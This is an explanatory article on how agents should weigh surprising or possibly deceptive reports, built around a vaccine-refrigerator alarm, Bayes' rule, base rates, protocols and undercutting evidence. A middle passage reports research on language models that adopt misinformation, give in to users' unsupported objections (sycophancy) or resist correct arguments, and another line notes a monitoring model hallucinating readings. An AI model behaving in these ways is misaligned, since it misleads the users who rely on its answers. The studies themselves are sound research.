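# How agents should handle anomalous or deceptive observations

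## What an agent can conclude from a surprising observation

An anomalous observation is one that conflicts with what an agent had reason to expect. The agent may be a person, a company, a control system or a computer program. The surprise can come from the world itself or from something between the world and the agent, such as an instrument, a messenger or the agent's own memory. Several fields study how to tell which. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how strongly to believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs, provides a way to compare the rival explanations. Statistics and control engineering supply tests for bad data, game theory deals with people who lie, and decision theory covers what to do while the cause is still unknown.

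This section distinguishes between a report and its content, which people conflate in ordinary speech. The *report* is the observation as it reached the agent, such as a reading, a message, a percept, or the output of a software tool. The *content* is the claim about the world in the report. A real report can have false content, so an agent can be certain that it received the report and still doubt the content.

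### Five explanations for one reading

A clinic keeps its vaccines in a refrigerator at 5 °C. The *Vaccine Storage Troubleshooting Worksheet* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists 2 to 8 °C as the acceptable range. The thermometer suddenly reads 25 °C.

The reading might be chance noise. Every instrument's readings scatter around the true value, and occasionally one falls far from it. If that happened here, the clinic should take another reading and carry on.

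The vaccine store may also have actually warmed, because the power failed or someone left the door open. In that case the observation is accurate, the vaccines may be spoiling, and the clinic should move them at once.

A fault is an unintended failure of a sensor, a channel or a source that produces a false report. If the probe has broken, the vaccines are fine and moving them gains nothing, but the thermometer needs replacing quickly because until then nobody will notice if the refrigerator does fail.

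Deception is a false or misleading report from someone who wants the agent to believe or do something. For example, a thief might want the clinic's staff to carry the vaccines out of a locked room. The staff's natural response, moving the vaccines to protect them, would then help the thief. If the thief controls the display, checking it again is useless, so the clinic needs a reading from a source the thief can't tamper with.

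The last possibility is internal error, a failure of the agent's own perception, memory or reasoning. A tired nurse might read 2.5 as 25. A language model that monitors the store might report a number that no thermometer sent, an error researchers call hallucination. In both cases, the remedy is to check the original record of the reading, because a new thermometer would not fix the error.

So the right action depends on the explanation, and some of these actions do damage if a different explanation is true. The official procedure partly avoids this problem by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. CDC's *Temperature Monitoring* tells staff to label the exposed vaccines "do not use" and store them separately at the correct temperature, without throwing them away. Staff should also check that the thermometer is in the centre of the vaccines, then ask the manufacturer or the health department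 whether the doses are still good. If the alarm keeps going off, CDC advises leaving it connected until someone has found the cause, and checking the power supply, doors and thermostat first. These steps deal with warming and a misplaced probe, but they offer little protection against a person who tampers with the readings.

Doing nothing is also a common mistake. *Ask the Experts*, an advice page from the vaccination organisation Immunize.org, warns of staff who carefully write down out-of-range temperatures but don't act on them.

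### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

To choose among the explanations, the clinic has to judge how probable each one is. Probability here means a degree of belief, or credence, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most people don't have such exact numbers in mind, and Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, lists this among the standard objections to the Bayesian approach. But the numbers do have a practical meaning in the account Loewer gives, where a person's degree of belief in a proposition measures how willing they are to act on it to get what they want.

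Bayes' rule governs how a new report should change these degrees of belief. Its most convenient form uses odds. The odds of one explanation against another are the ratio of their probabilities, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds before the agent takes the report into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the report is under one explanation than under the other. Written out for explanations A and B and a report R:

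P(A given R) / P(B given R) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(R given A) / P(R given B)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives the theorem from the definition of conditional probability. The algebra isn't open to dispute, so disagreements come from the inputs, mostly the prior odds. People can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data while disagreeing about how plausible it was to begin with.

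A report can therefore support one explanation only by counting against another, an idea central to the account of evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. A reading of 25 °C is very improbable if the store is cold and the thermometer works, so it is strong evidence that at least one of those beliefs is false. But the reading is about equally probable whether the store has warmed to 25 °C or the probe has jammed at 25 °C. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is close to 1, so their odds stay roughly where they were before the alarm. To tell which is right, the clinic needs an observation that would differ between them, such as whether a bottle of water from the same shelf feels warm.

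### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A *detector* is a rule that raises an alarm when reports differ too much from a model's predictions. It can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*) or fail to raise one when something is (a *miss*).

Suppose an event happens on 1 day in 1,000, and a detector catches it 99% of the time but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the event has happened is about 9%, though many people would put it near 99%. The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the posterior odds are 99 to 999. Counting days gives the same result. In 100,000 days the event happens 100 times and the detector catches 99 of them, but it also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary days, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are genuine.

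The alarm raised the probability about ninetyfold, but from a very low starting point. Overlooking that starting point is the base-rate fallacy. Surprising reports tend to start from a low probability too, because by definition they describe something the agent thought unlikely.

Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm reflects a real event only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. A second alarm from another detector would raise it to about 91% if the two detectors' errors are independent, which is often doubtful.

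Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a harder case, a small computer network that writes a million log entries a day, of which about 20 belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. The traffic figures are his assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggest that people stop trusting an alarm well before it becomes that unreliable, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

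### From belief to action

When the probability is 9%, whether the agent should respond also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be for it. In decision theory, a number called the *utility* represents this. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

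Suppose that responding to the alarm means a loss of 1 unit and always prevents the harm, while ignoring a real event means a loss of 100. Ignoring the alarm then has an expected loss of 0.09 × 100, or 9 units, so the agent should respond, even though the alarm is about ten times more likely to be false than true. If ignoring a real event meant a loss of only 5 units, the expected loss would be 0.45, and ignoring the alarm would be the better choice. The agent's belief is the same in both cases, but the best action also depends on the size of the losses, so an agent can be right to act on a report that it thinks is probably false.

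An agent goes wrong if it responds to every surprising observation in the same way. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this problem in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### Credulity and dogmatism

*Credulity* is taking a report at face value, without considering fault, deception or internal error as explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes doing this himself in his essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. He heard an odd story second-hand in an internet chatroom and, instead of doubting it, stretched his beliefs about the world to fit it. The events had never happened. He concluded that a model able to explain any outcome contains no knowledge. The same conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis that allows for every possible report must spread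 its probability thinly over all of them, so any one report gives it little support.

*Dogmatism* means explaining away every surprise, so that no report changes the agent's view of the world. It is harder to catch because each step can be reasonable. Suppose a clinic expects its refrigerator thermometer to show 5 °C. That prediction assumes that the refrigerator is cold and that the thermometer works. A reading of 25 °C shows that at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but not which one. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, calls background beliefs like the one about the thermometer auxiliary hypotheses. He argues that a rational agent can blame them for a failed prediction without any wishful thinking. If the clinic trusts its refrigerator far more than its thermometer, it is right to suspect the thermometer first.

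An agent errs if it explains away a surprising reading without accepting what the explanation implies. If the clinic's thermometer is broken, its earlier readings of 5 °C are also much less reliable, and the clinic knows less about its vaccines than it thought. If a second and a third thermometer also show 25 °C, the clinic must suppose three separate faults, which is far less probable than one. An agent that began completely certain of its belief would not change its mind even then, because a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule by itself does not forbid starting with such certainty. Loewer notes that some critics think the Bayesian conditions are so weak that almost any reasoning can be made to satisfy them.

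An agent that tries to correct its credulity by becoming more suspicious can easily become dogmatic. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* uses signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, to distinguish between how well people can tell true claims from false ones and how readily they judge claims true in general. Someone who only becomes less ready to believe will accept fewer false reports but also fewer true ones.

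This has happened in experiments on people. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong various fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news items about misinformation, then asked them to rate true and false claims. Most of the measures lowered belief in the false claims, and most also lowered belief in the true ones. In the United States, though, the fact-checks still widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims, and a follow-up there found that all the effects had vanished within a week. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports that players of a game that teaches people to recognise fake news similarly became less naive and more distrustful, but not significantly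 better at telling true news from false.

More suspicion may also address the smaller of two errors, believing what is false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people distinguish true from false news rather well, but are slightly more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

Developers of language models have met the same trade-off. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B to resist misleading arguments. The rate at which it adopted misinformation fell from 61% to 15%, but it also began to resist correct arguments. Training it both to resist misleading arguments and to accept correct ones gave a misinformation rate of 23% and the best overall accuracy on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion.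 This model tended to switch answers when it assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to its own, which at least resembles comparing explanations.

Training a model both to resist unsupported objections and to update on real evidence doesn't guarantee that it will do both well. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four smaller models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of factual claims, one model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers when shown real evidence fell by about 50 points. On another set, the same model improved in both respects. Training on both goals at once reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. Current commercial models differ in a similar way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form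 of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but was also far less likely to adopt an answer from a source described as trustworthy (27% against 98%).

Some of the conflict may come from unfinished reasoning. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in to pressure and correcting its own mistakes behave like a single tendency to change its answer. When it has room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

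## Stating what was observed before drawing conclusions from it

When the clinic's thermometer shows 25 °C, a nurse can log the reading ("the thermometer showed 25 °C") or the conclusion drawn from it ("the store is at 25 °C"). The difference rarely matters unless someone later finds a fault in the thermometer. An agent that recorded only the conclusion may then be unable to revise it.

### Why the evidence should be the report

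*Conditioning* is the standard way of using Bayes' rule to take in evidence. When an agent learns E, its new probability for any claim H becomes its old probability for H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H given E)

If H is E itself, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent becomes certain of whatever it conditions on. It then can't change its mind about E, whatever evidence comes later, just like the dogmatic agent that starts out certain.

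Suppose the clinic starts with a 1% probability that the store has warmed to 25 °C and, independently, a 2% probability that the probe has jammed at 25 °C. A working probe shows the true temperature. The probability of a 25 °C reading is then 0.01 × 0.98 (warm store, working probe) plus 0.02 (jammed probe), which is 0.0298. A warm store always gives this reading, so after seeing it, the clinic should raise the probability that the store is warm to 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%. If a technician then finds that the probe has jammed, the probability falls back to 1%, because a jammed probe shows 25 °C whatever the store's temperature.

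If the clinic conditions on "the store is at 25 °C" instead, the probability that the store is warm goes to 100% and stays there after the technician's visit. The clinic then believes both that the probe is broken and that the store is certainly warm, although the broken probe was its only evidence of warmth. A computer program makes the same mistake if it overwrites its stored temperature with each new reading and doesn't record where the value came from.

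### The Monty Hall problem

Logging the report isn't quite enough, because its meaning also depends on which other reports the agent could have received. The *protocol* is the rule that determines which reports the agent would receive in which circumstances. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to door 2.

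Suppose a contestant picks door 1 of three doors, each with a 1/3 probability of hiding the car. One host knows where the car is and must open a losing door that the contestant didn't pick. If the car is behind door 1, he chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random. Another host doesn't know where the car is and always opens door 2 or door 3 at random. He could have revealed the car, but this time he happened to reveal a goat.

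| Car is behind | Informed host: chance of this report | Informed host: new probability | Random host: chance of this report | Random host: new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the informed host, multiplying each prior by the chance of the report gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so the contestant should switch. For the random host, the products are 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which total 1/3, so each remaining door has probability 1/2 and switching makes no difference. A third host might open a door only when the contestant has already picked the car, in which case switching always loses, even though the contestant sees the same goat behind the same door in all three games.

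The answer also depends on the informed host's habits. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/(1 + q). This is 2/3 when he chooses at random, but it can be anything from 1/2 to 1. A contestant who doesn't know q still knows that switching can't lower the chance of winning, but has no single probability for door 2.

A clinic manager can misread a message in the same way. Suppose the manager gets a text with a probe reading of 25 °C, and each working probe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a stray reading that high. A stray reading would be a rare coincidence if the manager had asked about that particular probe, but if the software checks 100 probes and forwards the highest reading, the chance that at least one is stray is about 9.5%.

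### Shafer and the two aces

In 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer used a card puzzle to argue that probability theory needs protocols. According to Neufeld and Finnestad in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, Shafer wanted to reintroduce protocols into the theory to specify how a person obtains the information they condition on.

*Drawing Two Aces*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a puzzle in which a player draws two cards from a deck containing the ace of spades, the ace of hearts and two other cards. If someone asks "Do you have the ace of spades?", a yes leaves three possible hands, one of which has both aces, so the probability of two aces is 1/3. If the question is "Do you have an ace?", a yes leaves five possible hands and the probability is 1/5.

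Now suppose that the player, having said yes to "Do you have an ace?", picks one of their aces at random and says that it is the ace of spades. The probability that they hold both aces stays at 1/5. It would rise to 1/3 if we considered only that the player holds the ace of spades, but a player with both aces would have named that card only half the time. A commenter on *Drawing Two Aces* therefore gives that hand half the weight of each of the other two hands with the ace of spades, which makes the probability (1/2)/(2 + 1/2), or 1/5. The commenter had once got a similar puzzle wrong by forgetting that their evidence was the player *telling* them about one card when the player might have named another.

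So an agent can use P(H given E) as its new probability for H only if it learns nothing beyond the truth of E. When nobody has fixed a protocol, the agent has to judge how probable the report was under each possibility, and sometimes it has little basis for that judgment. In a later article, *Comment*, Shafer (2021) discusses Gong and Meng's finding that the whole idea of updating becomes problematic once probabilities are imprecise. The contestant who doesn't know q is in this position.

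### When conditioning on content is safe

Conditioning on a report's content is simpler than modelling every report that might have arrived, so it is useful to know when both give the same answer. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) compares two ways of listing the possibilities. The *naive space* contains only states of the world, such as the three positions of the car. The *sophisticated space* contains pairs of a state and a report, so it includes the protocol. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is correct, so the naive space can be used when it gives the same answer.

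Suppose a report amounts to "the truth is somewhere in the set U". Conditioning on U in the naive space gives the correct answer exactly when this equation holds for every two states w and v in U that have non-zero probability:

P(report U given w) = P(report U given v)

Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, or CAR. The report is a coarser description of the true state, and the condition requires that the choice of description doesn't depend on which state in U is true.

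In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), someone rolls a die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If the result is 3 or 4, they toss a coin to choose the announcement. Naive conditioning on "1 to 4" gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But a 1 or a 2 always leads to this announcement, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it half the time. The correct probabilities are therefore 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

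CAR always holds if the possible reports don't overlap. A working thermometer that displays whole degrees meets this condition, since each temperature gives only one display. CAR also holds if the choice of sensor doesn't depend on the state of the world, and the state then determines what that sensor shows. The random Monty Hall host is an example, because he picks a door without regard to where the car is.

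CAR fails in almost every case, even with just two overlapping reports. Grünwald and Halpern show this with three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. Naive conditioning raises *a*'s chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, which is right only if the jailer always names *b* when he can. Under that protocol, hearing *c* would mean that *a* was certain to die, but naive conditioning would still give 1/2. No protocol makes the naive answer right for both of the jailer's replies.

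An agent usually can't tell from the reports alone whether CAR holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many possible reports, any pattern of reports is compatible with CAR. In a drug trial where some patients drop out, for instance, the remaining data can't show whether the drug worked differently for them. The agent has to learn the protocol another way, such as by asking how the data came to be missing.

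The result also assumes that every report is true. If CAR holds, the selection of true reports won't mislead an agent, but a broken thermometer or a liar still can. An agent that suspects either one should condition on having received the report rather than on its content.

The sophisticated space can be enormous, and sometimes the agent can't list the possible reports until one arrives. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier who radios headquarters and receives odds about her position that she could hardly have anticipated. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for cases where naive conditioning fails and the protocol is unknown. Grünwald and Halpern mention the simpler option of ignoring the extra information. They say this often does better than the naive methods, but they leave the proof for later work.

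### Jeffrey conditioning

Sometimes an observation doesn't make any statement certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a piece of cloth that looks green by candlelight but might be blue or even violet. Gallow (2014), in *How to learn from theory-dependent evidence; or commutativity and holism*, describes a similar case of a colour patch in poor light. After a brief look, someone might reasonably think the patch is twice as likely to be green as blue.

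Jeffrey's rule starts from a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the observation changes the probabilities of E1, E2 and so on to q1, q2 and so on, the new probability of any claim A is:

new P(A) = P(A given E1) × q1 + P(A given E2) × q2 + ...

Suppose a customer will buy the cloth with probability 0.8 if it is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is violet. A shopkeeper who thinks the colours equally likely puts the chance of a sale at about 0.43. After seeing the cloth by candlelight, the shopkeeper assigns 0.7 to green, 0.2 to blue and 0.1 to violet, and the chance of a sale rises to 0.56 + 0.08 + 0.01, or 0.65. If the shopkeeper assigned 1 to one colour, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

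The rule applies only if the observation leaves the probability of a sale given each colour unchanged, though it may change the probabilities of the colours themselves. This condition is called *rigidity*. The candlelight observation meets it because it gives the shopkeeper no new information about the customer.

The rule also doesn't explain where the weights come from. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism*, calls this the inputs problem, and notes that without an answer an agent can change its beliefs however it likes and call the result Jeffrey conditioning. He thinks someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism has made a mistake, but the rule alone doesn't forbid that change.

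The form in which an agent stores the weight of each observation also matters. Suppose one look at a jellybean raises the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second look raises it to 0.9. If the agent stores those two probabilities and applies them in the opposite order, it ends at 0.8 instead of 0.9. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed storing how much each look multiplies the odds. Here the factors are 36 and 2.25, which raise the odds of red from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1 in either order. However, this method assumes that a look has the same force whatever the agent believes about the lighting.

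### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new evidence can weaken a belief. *Rebutting evidence* counts directly against the belief. *Undercutting evidence* weakens a report's support for the belief without showing that the belief is false.

In an example from *Problems for Credulism*, Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which suggests that Precious can fly. If Orna says that Precious is a dog, she rebuts that conclusion. If Ursula says that Ernie was only guessing, she undercuts it, even if she knows nothing about Precious.

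At the clinic, a cold bottle of water from the same shelf would rebut the reading of 25 °C, and a technician finding that the probe had jammed would undercut it. The cold bottle could lower the probability that the store is warm to below what it was before the alarm. The jammed probe only removes the reading's support, so the probability in the earlier calculation returned to 1% and didn't fall further.

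### Weisberg's objection

Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey conditioning can't deal properly with undercutting evidence. Suppose a jellybean looks red, and the probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The viewer then notices that the lamps have a red tint. The probability should go back to 0.1, but under Jeffrey conditioning it stays at 0.9.

The proof assumes that, before looking, the viewer thinks the lamps have nothing to do with the jellybean's real colour, so tinted lamps are equally probable whether or not it is red. Jeffrey conditioning on the jellybean's colour changes the probability of red but, because of rigidity, keeps the probability of tinted lamps given each colour fixed. Tinted lamps are therefore still equally probable whatever the colour. Learning that the lamps are tinted then leaves the probability of red unchanged, when it should lower it.

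Conditioning on "the jellybean looks red", as suggested at the start of this section, works for the lamps, but Weisberg argues that evidence can undercut that claim too. For example, a neurology laboratory might phone to say that the viewer is a poor judge of how colours look to them. Retreating to "it seems to look red" invites the same sort of doubt. The viewer also cannot choose what to condition on according to what they already believe, because people who made the same observations in a different order would then reach different conclusions. Someone who saw the lamps first would condition on "it looks red", while someone who saw the jellybean first would already have conditioned on "it is red".

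Weisberg extended the argument in a paper printed in 2015. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, reports that the extension covers ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, two other ways to represent degrees of belief. Huber denies that the argument is a problem for any of these theories.

### Gallow's reply

Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument against both existing rules and offers a new one. On his account, an observation can supply evidence that depends on a background theory. Seeing a red cube gives the evidence "the cube is red" if the lighting is normal, and no evidence about its colour if the lighting is a trick. For background theories T1, T2 and so on, which supply evidence E1, E2 and so on, his basic rule is:

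new P(A) = P(A given T1 and E1) × P(T1) + P(A given T2 and E2) × P(T2) + ...

Suppose the lighting is normal with probability 0.9, and the cube is equally likely to be red or green. After the observation, the probability that the cube is red is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. If the viewer then learns that the lighting is a trick, that probability falls back to 0.5.

If a viewer who sees a red-looking cube conditions on the sentence "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", they rule out only the case of normal lighting and a green cube. This raises their probability of trick lighting from 10% to about 18%. A cube that looked green would have had the same effect, so the viewer would be certain to become more suspicious whatever they saw. Gallow shows how a bookmaker could profit from this. The viewer pays $99 for a bet that returns $110 if the lighting is normal, then sells it back for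 $90 after looking, for a certain loss of $9.

Gallow's basic rule has two drawbacks. First, the result can depend on the order of the observations. He avoids this by having the agent keep its initial probabilities and recalculate from all its evidence together. Second, the rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories. If trick lights make things look red twice as often as not, a red appearance should raise the probability of a trick, but the basic rule leaves it unchanged. His extended rule corrects this by raising or lowering each theory's probability according to how well it predicted the evidence on which the theories agree.

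Other philosophers defend the older rule. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity fails, and that with a suitable partition later undercutting evidence has its proper effect. In the cube example, the viewer could weight combinations of colour and lighting, giving 0.9 to red with normal light and 0.05 each to red and green with trick light. These weights reproduce Gallow's 0.95 and the later fall to 0.5. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, argues that an observation can change several beliefs at once before any rule applies, and that this step can create the missing connection between colour and lighting. Weisberg replies to such proposals that a partition this fine can produce any result, so whatever sets the weights determines the result.

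These positions place different requirements on an agent's design. Ordinary conditioning on reports requires a record of readings that the agent treats as certain, and a model of how probable each reading is for each state of the store and the probe. Jeffrey conditioning with Wagner's remedy doesn't require the readings to be certain, but the part of the agent that interprets the thermometer must supply probabilities for combinations such as "warm store, working probe". If it passes on only "90% likely to be warm", the agent can't later remove the effect of a jammed probe. Gallow's rule requires each observation to include its conditions ("if the probe works, the store is warm; if it has jammed, nothing follows"), and the agent must store its initial probabilities and all the evidence.

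Ordinary conditioning on the readings is enough for a clinic with a reliable electronic log. Gallow concedes that in the simple lighting case, conditioning on how the cube appears gives the same numbers as his rule. His rule becomes useful when the agent has reason to doubt the record itself.

### What an agent should store

A useful log entry might be: "Probe 2 sent 25.0 °C at 14:05. It sends a reading every ten minutes." This contains the reported value, its source, its time and the reporting schedule.

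The report should match what arrived as closely as possible, including the units, so that someone can later notice that 2.5 became 25. It should also record the source and time, so that old conclusions can be corrected. If a technician finds that probe 2 has been faulty since Monday, the clinic can look up what that probe sent after the fault began and recalculate without it. Together, the source and time also prevent double counting, because they show that a nurse's email about the 14:05 reading repeats the same report.

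The protocol determines what both messages and silence mean. If probe 2 sends a reading every ten minutes and nothing arrives at 14:15, something has gone wrong with the probe or the connection. If it sends a message only when the temperature passes 8 °C, the clinic would receive nothing whether the store was cold or the probe's battery was dead.

With ordinary conditioning, an agent that never loses evidence can in principle discard each report after updating, because its new probabilities already include the report's information. This holds only while its model of the source stays the same. If the clinic learns of a type of fault it had never considered, its current probabilities don't show how much of its confidence came from the affected probe, so it has to go back to the reports. Keeping every report may take too much memory, as Grünwald and Halpern point out. An agent with limited storage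 can keep a separate summary for each source and period, so it can still remove one source's contribution without starting again.

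## Listing the rival explanations and weighing them

Once the clinic has logged the 25 °C reading, it can compare the explanations using the same arithmetic as for the three doors in the Monty Hall problem. Each explanation's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the reading if that explanation is true.

### The vaccine store in numbers

Suppose the clinic settles on the following figures for one day. They are illustrative, and smaller than the round numbers in the earlier example of the jammed probe.

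| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the reading | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warming | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 56% |
| Fault | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 28% |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 14% |
| Internal error | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.000004 | 1% |

If the store has really warmed, it could have reached any of several temperatures, so the probability of a 25 °C reading is only 0.2. A broken probe might freeze at its last value, go blank or show something absurd, and a nurse can misread a display in many ways, so the probability is 0.02 under each of these explanations. A thief who wants the staff to carry the vaccines out would choose a number that is alarming but believable, and 25 °C is an obvious choice.

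Faults are five times as common as real warming, but the reading is ten times as likely under warming as under a fault, so warming is now twice as probable. The reading also raises the probability of tampering from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7. The table leaves out chance noise, but even if a working thermometer in a cold store showed 25 °C once in a million readings, the probability of noise would be less than 0.3%.

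The result depends much more on some of these guesses than on others:

| Change to the inputs | Warming | Fault | Tampering | Internal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 28% | 14% | 1% |
| Prior for a fault doubled, to 0.01 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1% |
| Probability of 25 °C from a faulty probe raised to 0.2 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Prior for tampering raised to 0.001 | 25% | 12% | 62% | 0.5% |
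| Prior for internal error raised to 0.002 | 51% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

A tenfold mistake in the prior for tampering changes which explanation ranks first, but the same mistake for internal error hardly matters. The probability that a faulty probe would read 25 °C matters as much as the priors. A probe that has slipped out of the refrigerator reads room temperature, and if this model of probe usually fails that way, a fault becomes by far the best explanation. The clinic would therefore learn more by asking the manufacturer about typical failures than by estimating how often nurses misread displays. If all four priors were too low by the same factor, the percentages would stay the same, because only the ratios between the priors matter.

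Ruling out the leading explanation can make a minor one important. Suppose a bottle of water from the same shelf feels cold, which has a probability of 0.02 if the store has warmed and 0.98 otherwise. The probability of warming falls to about 3%, while that of a fault rises to 63% and that of tampering to 32%. Staff who relax after finding the cold bottle overlook a nearly one in three chance that someone is interfering with their equipment.

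The clinic can estimate the prior for a fault from its repair records, but it may have no record of tampering. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to find a prior in such cases, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes explains in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook. For example, suppose a Mr Smith is said to be able to always guess a number another person has written down. Most people feel only that this is very unlikely. To put a figure on that belief, they can imagine that trickery is impossible and that Smith keeps guessing single digits correctly. Each correct guess multiplies the odds that he has the power by 10, so a person who would be undecided after ten correct guesses must have started with odds of about 1 to 10 billion. Jaynes gives the same odds himself and rejects zero as too dogmatic.

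### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Jaynes tests this prior on an experiment that seemed to prove telepathy. In 1954 Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman published tests in which Gloria Stewart tried to name which of five cards another person had in mind. Random guesses would be right a fifth of the time, which in 37,100 trials means an average of 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 (25.4%), 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

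Compare chance with the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart was telepathic enough to be right 25.36% of the time. Each correct guess multiplies the odds of telepathy by 0.2536/0.2, or about 1.27, and each of the 27,690 wrong guesses multiplies them by 0.7464/0.8, or about 0.93. Altogether:

likelihood ratio = (0.2536/0.2)^9,410 × (0.7464/0.8)^27,690 ≈ 10^136

If chance were the only rival explanation, this evidence would overwhelm any prior except zero. Even someone who started with Jaynes's odds of 1 to 10 billion would end up practically certain of telepathy.

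Jaynes still didn't believe it. He hadn't watched the experiment and had only Soal and Bateman's report. Someone might have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart might have been tricking the experimenters for fun, using a small mirror that nobody noticed. The experimenters might have left out her bad days, or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, because his argument doesn't depend on who was fooled or why. He assumes that any of these could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, and he thought each was more probable than telepathy to begin with, so the report left him believing in deception.

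A more impressive score wouldn't have helped. Suppose the prior probability of telepathy is one in a million and that of deception is one in a thousand, with chance taking the rest. Telepathy and deception predict the score equally well, and both predict it better than chance by the factor in the first column:

| How much better than chance | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
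| 1,000 times | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 10^136 times | practically 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

As the score becomes more extreme, probability shifts from chance to deception and telepathy in proportion to their priors. Deception gets almost all of it because its prior was a thousand times that of telepathy.

### The ceiling on what a report can prove

The same limit applies to any report that a deceiver could have produced. Let C be the claim that the report's content is true, D the claim that the report is a deception, and R the report itself. If deception predicts the report at least as well as the content does, the likelihood ratio of C to D is at most 1, and the odds of content against deception cannot rise above the prior odds. Any further explanation on the list can only take more probability away. So:

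P(C given R) ≤ P(C) / [P(C) + P(D)]

With priors of 0.000001 for the content and 0.001 for deception, the ceiling is 0.000001/0.001001, or about 0.1%. The report has still made the content about a thousand times more probable than before. Hearing it again from the same source doesn't raise the ceiling, because a deceiver can repeat a false report as easily as an honest source can repeat a true one. A fault sets the same sort of limit if it makes the reading as likely as the content does.

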